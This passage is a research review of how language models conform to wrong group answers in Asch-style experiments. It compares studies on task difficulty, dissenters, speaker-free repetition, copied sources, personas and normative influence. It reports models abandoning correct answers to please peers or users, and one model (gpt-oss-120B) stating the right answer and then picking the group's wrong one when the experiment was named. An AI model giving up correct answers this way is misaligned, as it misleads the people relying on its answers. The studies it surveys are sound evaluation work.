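Nearly every model in these studies conforms to some extent, but the amount varies widely. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, four wrong participants reversed between 1.8 and 83.7 per cent of a model's correct MMLU answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found an average conformity rate of only 13.3 per cent for 12 open-weight models facing seven wrong participants, across nine tasks that included a text version of Asch's line task. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached 40.8 per cent, while no other exceeded 16.9 per cent.

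Conformity depends about as much on the task as on the model. Hussain and Nielbo found average conformity rates of 22.8 per cent on MMLU, 54.8 per cent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions without answer options. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, models conformed more where they were less accurate (a correlation of −.92). Zhu and colleagues had found a correlation of −.78 for Llama 3 8B alone. A single figure for models' conformity would therefore mostly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

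Asch found that individuals were very consistent from round to round, and wanted to know whether they would also be consistent in other situations. Models' consistency depends on how different the situations are. Ranking models by conformity gave almost the same order on MMLU and GPQA (a rank correlation of .97), but the order on SimpleQA was only moderately similar to those two (.74 and .65). Yi-1.5 34B conformed least on both multiple-choice tests, yet it gave up 63 per cent of its correct answers on SimpleQA. A low conformity rate in one format therefore doesn't show that a model is independent in general.

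The evidence on model size conflicts. BenchForm compared sizes within a few model families and found that larger models were more independent. Hussain and Nielbo found no relationship across 19 families, with a correlation of .01 on MMLU. Their smallest model had 14 billion parameters, though, while the most compliant models in BenchForm had 7 or 8 billion. Size may matter mainly among small models, or it may matter only because larger models in the same family answer more questions correctly.

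Models generally conformed more when they faced more opponents, as people did in Asch's experiments, but the results for a single dissenter are much less consistent. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, one correct dissenter lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent, a reduction of about a third, compared with three quarters in Asch's experiments. A "devil's advocate" who gave a different wrong answer had no reliable effect, whereas dissenters who did so in Asch's experiments clearly reduced conformity.

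Soffer and colleagues found that the effect of a dissenter who gave the correct answer depended on whether the dissenter shared the model's group label. They told models that each participant belonged to a group, such as Blue or Green, or AI or human. A wrong majority from the model's own group reversed 16.7 per cent of its correct answers. Adding a correct dissenter from the same group barely changed the figure, to 16.4 per cent, while adding one from the other group raised it to 21.4 per cent.

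## Telling social pressure from other reasons to change an answer

Suppose again that an assistant changes its answer from Canberra to Sydney after five participants have said Sydney. The conformity rate counts this change whatever the reason for it, and social pressure is only one possible reason. The table lists four others, each with a change to the experiment that would help test it.

| Other reason for the change | Control | Result that would support it |
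|---|---|---|
| The group's answer is evidence | State how accurate the participants are and whether they answered independently | The model switches only when the evidence outweighs its own confidence |
| The prompt repeats the wrong answer | Keep the repeated answer but remove the participants | The model changes its answer just as often |
| The model recognises a famous experiment | Leave the experiment unnamed and replace its content with an invented equivalent | Conformity disappears |
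| The prompt tells the model to be agreeable | Remove that instruction but keep the group | Conformity disappears |

### When it is reasonable to switch

Suppose a question has two options, and a model is 70 per cent sure of A. Three peers, who are each right 60 per cent of the time and have answered independently, all choose B. If A is correct, all three made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 0.064. If B is correct, all three were right, which has a probability of 0.6³, or 0.216. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these figures with the model's initial confidence:

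P(A | all three choose B) = (0.7 × 0.064) / (0.7 × 0.064 + 0.3 × 0.216) ≈ 0.41

B is now the more likely answer, so it is reasonable to switch, although an experiment would count the switch as conformity.

If all three peers copied B from one source that is right 60 per cent of the time, their answers are worth only one:

P(A | one source says B) = (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The model should then keep its answer. It should also keep its answer if it was 95 per cent sure at the start, since three independent peers would lower its confidence only to 85 per cent. It would take eight to make B more likely.

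Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has more options, because mistaken peers will often choose different wrong answers. Suppose the question has four options, the model is 70 per cent confident in A and divides the remaining 30 per cent equally among the other three, and mistaken peers choose at random among the wrong answers. Three peers who agree on B then lower the model's confidence in A to about 7 per cent. This overstates the evidence if one wrong answer is especially tempting, because independent peers may then make the same mistake. Conformity experiments usually leave out how accurate the peers are, so we can't calculate how often the model should have switched.

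In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions, each with a wrong answer attributed to a source. They told the models what percentage of earlier questions the source had answered correctly. The higher the percentage, the more often the models adopted the wrong answer. The models also adopted answers attributed to an expert or a reference work far more often than answers attributed to the user.

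Models may still give too little weight to their own answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe how an outside answer changes a model's odds, the probability of one answer divided by the probability of another:

log(new odds) = w × log(old odds) + effect of the outside answer

Under Bayes' rule, w is 1. In nine open-weight models that solved arithmetic problems, it was between 0.20 and 0.65. With a w of 0.4, the model in the example would start from odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of A instead of 2.3 to 1. A single peer who is right 60 per cent of the time would lower its confidence in A to 48 per cent, so it would switch after one peer instead of three. The outside answers in the arithmetic study came from a user or a software tool, not a group, so a model can give way too easily without any group pressure.

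We also can't tell why a model changed its estimate by checking whether the new one is better. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' probability estimates with those that Bayes' rule would give. When models had moved too far towards a claim, sycophancy made their estimates worse. When they had moved too little, sycophancy nearly always happened to make their estimates better.

### Copies of one source

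The difference between 41 and 61 per cent in the example depends on whether the model detects that its peers copied one another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with news reports. They showed four models false claims about invented people, so the models had no other information to check the claims against. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted.

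| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated the copies as confirmation, even with the warning note. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake and accepted none of the claims that carried the note. It should have accepted about 64 per cent of them, because three copies provide only as much evidence as one report. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note. It may have taken the note to mean that the reports were unreliable.

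Peers that are language models may not be independent even if none copies another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging other models' answers tended to make the same errors, and that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same provider. If the three peers in the example were models, a reasonable confidence in A would therefore probably be between 41 and 61 per cent.

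### Removing the speakers

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) separated the effect of a group's participants in a prompt from the effect of the answer they repeat. They had six small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model then saw a wrong answer asserted six times and answered the question again. The wrong answer was always the incorrect option to which the model had assigned the highest probability.

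In one version, numbered people gave the answer ("Person 1: The answer is B"). In another, a panel of expert professors gave it. The version without speakers only repeated the line "The answer is B" six times, under a heading that named nobody. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | No speaker | Numbered people | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.0 | 48.5 | 63.0 |
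| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 77.8 | 98.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 62.1 | 42.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.3 | 61.3 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8 | 60.9 | 95.4 |
| All six | 66.5 | 57.4 | 79.4 |

When the researchers asked the models to double-check their answers, only 10.3 per cent of correct answers became wrong. Most of the changes in the other conditions therefore came from the inserted text, and most of those did not require a speaker. Hu and Qu call the rate for text without a speaker a floor, and recommend attributing to speakers only the increase above it, which was 12.9 percentage points for the expert panel.

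However, the numbered people lowered the rate by 9.1 points, so speakers can't simply add pressure to a fixed effect of the text. They may also change how the model interprets the text. "The answer is B" could come from an answer key, but when "Person 1" says it, it becomes someone's opinion. If so, the control removes the speakers but makes the answer seem more authoritative. But when the researchers presented the lines as part of a corrupted log, which should carry little authority, the models still gave up 67.7 per cent of their correct answers, which counts against this explanation.

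Repetition alone doesn't explain the effect either. In a separate test of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, a single line with no speaker changed 91.6 per cent of correct answers, while six identical lines changed 74.7 per cent. Across all the models, six differently worded assertions had almost the same effect as six identical ones. When the lines named option E and the question had only options A to D, just 15.2 per cent of correct answers became wrong, so the effect depended largely on naming a real option.

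Another test of the same two models helps show how far they treated the text as evidence. When the prompt attributed the lines to a retrieved reference, 98.9 per cent of correct answers became wrong. When it called them an unrelated random string, the figure fell to 52.0 per cent. The stated source therefore made a difference. But a random string is not evidence, and the models still gave up about half their correct answers, compared with 7.5 per cent when asked to double-check. Neither evidence nor social pressure explains this well, so simply having an answer in the prompt probably has a separate effect.

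### Naming the experiment

Asch's experiment is famous, so a model may have learned how participants usually behave in it. As with questionnaires, recognising the test could change the model's answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this with PsyAgentBench, a collection of classic psychology experiments adapted for models.

In the conformity test, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer before the model answered. The model matched lines by length in the textbook version and strings of symbols in the invented version. Half the prompts named the Asch conformity experiment, and the rest described a routine group task. The table shows how often each model gave the group's wrong answer, in per cent.

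| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |

The two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named it. In some of the replies where it conformed, it stated the correct length before choosing the group's answer, so it had not simply misjudged the lines.

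This result would be expected if gpt-oss-120B recognised the experiment and acted as a typical participant. But the name also contains the word "conformity", which the model may have taken as an instruction. Bose acknowledges both possibilities and suggests testing incorrect labels. A researcher could also leave out the word by calling the task "a replication of Solomon Asch's best-known experiment". If the model still conformed, it would have to be using what it had learned about Asch.

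A model could also recognise the experiment without being told, and resist because it has learned that the group is wrong. This might explain the zeros for unnamed lines. It is less likely to explain why conformity was also absent with the symbols, which should be harder for the model to recognise.

### Telling the model to be agreeable

Some of Bose's prompts also included a sentence describing the model as someone who is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly". The next table shows how often models conformed when the prompt both included this sentence and named the experiment.

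| Model | Lines | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% |

The added sentence raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity on the line task from 0.4 to 46.2 per cent. Researchers who used this persona in every prompt could easily have mistaken the effect of the instruction for a general tendency to conform. But the instruction can't fully explain the increase, because it had little effect when the task used symbols. The increase may have required both the instruction and the familiar experiment.

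The two tasks also differed in difficulty. The Llama models sometimes made mistakes with the symbols even without a group. But models usually conform more on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably did not cause such a large drop.

Telling a model that its character values group harmony is almost an instruction to conform, because valuing harmony is so close to agreeing with the group. A better test would describe an agreeable character through behaviour unrelated to conformity, such as remembering birthdays or helping neighbours move house. If the model still conformed more, the result would be harder to explain as only following the wording of the prompt.

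The conformity test covered three open-weight models and used scripted peers, one-sentence personas and only one invented version of the task. It shows that a label or a persona can produce conformity, but not that all conformity in models comes from labels or personas.

### Two motives for conforming

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of social influence, following a 1955 paper by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard. People may follow others because they think the others may be right, which is informational influence, or because they want to be accepted or avoid conflict, which is normative influence. The Bayesian example describes informational influence. Some of Asch's participants suspected that the group was mistaken but went along with it, and their behavior is closer to normative influence.

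A researcher can test for normative influence by changing the social consequences of an answer without adding evidence about which answer is right. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and two Llama 3.1 models. Each model played a participant in a 20-person meeting that had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. In the prompt, the model privately preferred one fruit, but all the peers it had asked preferred the other.

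The researchers changed one feature of the situation at a time:

- **A named ballot.** Four of the six models followed their peers more often when everyone could see their vote than when the ballot was secret.
- **A performance review.** Five models conformed more when the vote would count in their review. GPT-5.1 had hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to this.
- **A continuing relationship.** Four models conformed more when they would keep working with the same people. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time in the named ballot, so it had no room to increase.
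- **Better-informed peers.** Five models conformed more when their peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. This tests informational influence.

The named ballot is the most useful comparison. Which fruit would look better doesn't depend on who can see the vote, so evidence can't explain the difference between the two ballots. Repetition can't explain it either, because both ballots came with the same peer opinions.

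Even so, the model may only have written what a person in such a meeting would plausibly do, without any motive to be accepted. Giving way over a piece of fruit also does no harm, and many people would consider it polite. A harder test would use a factual question where giving way means giving a wrong answer. The researchers collected 120 votes for each rate, but many of those from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 were probably repeats, because these models ran at a temperature of zero.

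Bito and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of influence inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded its activations just before it voted and calculated how these differed between the named and secret ballots, and between informed and uninformed peers. The two differences pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers (successive stages of the model's computation), but became much more similar in the last five. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different internal mechanisms.

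This is weak evidence because one pair of prompts differed in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting, so we would expect different activations even if neither sentence affected conformity. A researcher could add the performance review to the comparison. If its effect on the activations was more like the named ballot's than the informed peers', the case for a separate normative mechanism would be stronger.

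### Other tests of motive

Meaningless group labels also change the social situation without adding evidence, so a model that only weighed evidence should ignore them. When Soffer and colleagues assigned models to Group Blue, a wrong majority from Group Blue reversed 16.4 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 4.2 per cent for a majority from Group Green and 13.3 per cent when nobody had a label. When the models reasoned before answering, the gap narrowed, with 8.0 per cent reversed by a Blue majority and 4.8 per cent by a Green one. Much of this social effect may therefore come from answering without reasoning first.

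Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. If models agreed only to please, they should have followed the user's mistake less often when told the user wouldn't see the answer. But the mistake influenced them about equally in both cases. However, the prompts also said that the score depended only on being correct, which may have removed the reason to please the user in both conditions.

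When people give an answer they privately believe is wrong, this suggests normative influence. The same pattern is harder to interpret in models. Kawada and Kellis found that, on a set of logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked separately to check them. The answers came from a user or a tool, so there was no group to please. A model may fail to use its own check for reasons unrelated to acceptance, so private disagreement alone does not show a social motive.

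Rajasekaran and Vasileiou linked informational influence to shifts towards words that a model already used when alone, and described shifts towards words it had never used as closer to normative influence. But a group can also provide evidence for a word the model hadn't used, especially if it fits the sentence just as well. The distinction therefore describes how plausible the word already was to the model, rather than why the model adopted it.

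### Do the results conflict?

Several of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, with very different results. In the study by Hu and Qu, it changed 77.8 per cent of its correct answers in response to numbered people. In BenchForm, it changed 35.3 per cent in response to a group that was wrong. Bose found no conformity on the unnamed line task, and Bito and colleagues concluded that the model generally had a low tendency to conform. Since the model was the same in each study, the tasks and prompts must matter a great deal.

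Difficulty is probably part of the reason. Comparing line lengths written as numbers is very easy. Hu and Qu used harder questions and always promoted the wrong answer that the model was most likely to choose. But even when a model had initially given the correct answer a probability above 99 per cent, the speaker-free text changed its answer in 52 to 70 per cent of cases.

The order of events may also matter. Hu and Qu showed each model its first answer, inserted the wrong one and asked again, which could suggest to the model that its first answer was a mistake. In the line task, the model saw the group's answers before giving its own. A researcher could test whether the order matters by running the line task in two steps and the harder questions in one.

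The main findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of question. Hu and Qu studied factual and reasoning questions and found that most answer changes occurred even without a speaker. Bito and colleagues studied a choice with no correct answer and found that social consequences affected what models chose. Normative influence may matter more when a question has no correct answer, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of question with the same models and prompts.

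The evidence on current frontier models is weaker. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured large shifts by comparing prompts with and without the participants' answers. They did not test a version that repeated the group's word without any participants, so we can't tell how much of those shifts was due to social pressure.
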